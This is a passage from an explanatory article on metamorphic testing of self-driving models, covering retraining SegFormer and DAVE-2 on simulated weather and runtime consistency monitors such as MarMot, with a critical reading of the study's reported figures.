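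Image-level tests are still useful because they are fast enough to cover thousands of settings. A tester can use them to choose settings for the slower simulator runs, as long as these include some with small frame errors. Otherwise the tester may never simulate the small, steady errors that do the most damage.

### Retraining for simulated weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether training on simple alterations prepares a model for weather, which the simulators render in more detail. For segmentation, they trained SegFormer for one more pass on altered images of a street scene it had not seen, then tested it on another scene.

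| Condition | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.663 | 0.718 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 |

The score under ordinary conditions rose to 0.718 according to the table, or 0.78 according to the text. The table's figure is more plausible because it is in line with the gains for morning, overcast and sunset.

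The model was retrained on a new scene as well as new alterations, and the study has no control model trained on the same scene without alterations. The new scene could account for much of the gain of 0.04 to 0.06 in the four easier conditions, but it is less likely to explain the gains of 0.16 in fog and 0.27 in rain. The training alterations included artificial fog but not rain, so the rain result is the better evidence of transfer.

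For the driving model, a conventional controller supplied the correct steering and throttle. It followed known points along the road and ran in the background while DAVE-2 drove two new random roads with altered frames. DAVE-2 then trained for one more pass on the data. These are its results on the test roads in Udacity:

| Condition | Success before | Success after | Failures before | Failures after |
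|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 78% | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 12 | 6 |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 6 | 5 |
| Dark/overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 8 | 3 |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 9 | 3 |
| Starry | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 |

The 5% success rate for dark/overcast does not match the seven failures listed beside it. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a set of 15 test roads, but every other percentage matches 14 roads with the decimals cut off. Seven failures on 14 roads give a success rate of 50%, so the 5% is probably a typo. If so, the improvement in that condition was 35 percentage points, not the 80 that they highlight in their discussion.

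Even with that correction, retraining helped a great deal. If there were 14 roads, the model failed 69 of 112 runs across all eight conditions before retraining and 28 afterwards. But the retraining data also included two more roads, and the result without any weather improved by two roads, so the alterations may not explain all of the improvement.

Retraining also seems to have made the driving less smooth. Jitter rose in every condition except fog, and from 2.3% to 5.2% under ordinary conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues see this as a drawback of the training. But they measured jitter only on successful runs, and the retrained model completed more roads, probably including harder ones, which may explain part of the rise.

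All of these results come from simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over directly to real roads, where sensors wear out and add noise that a simulator can't fully reproduce.

### Using the relations while the car drives

A metamorphic relation that compares the model's two outputs directly needs no label, so a car can also check it during a journey. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe MarMot, a runtime monitor that uses five relations designed for driving. At each frame, MarMot compares the model's outputs for the original picture and altered copies, and calculates a confidence score. They also describe a monitor that applies nine alterations to each frame and calculates an anomaly score from the differences between the driving commands.

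Monitoring takes computing time. With five altered copies, the model has to process six pictures per frame. At 20 frames per second, that leaves about 8 milliseconds for each picture if the computer processes them one after another.

False alarms are another problem. At 20 frames per second, a car processes 72,000 frames in an hour. If the outputs disagree by chance in 0.1% of them, the monitor produces 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring several disagreements in a row would remove many of these but would also delay real warnings.

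A monitor of this kind detects inconsistent outputs, so it can miss consistent errors. If a model mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking in the original and in every copy, its outputs agree and the confidence score stays high. A broken model that always steers straight ahead also satisfies the relations for brightness and mirroring. It would violate the relation for shifted frames, which requires the steering angle to change, so a monitor should include at least one relation of that type.

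A tester can measure how useful the monitor is by running it in closed-loop tests and recording how long before each lane departure the alarm sounds. In the earlier example, a car with a constant steering error of 1 degree crosses the line after about 1.6 seconds. If the monitor needs one second of frames to raise the alarm, the driver or a backup system has about 0.6 seconds to respond.
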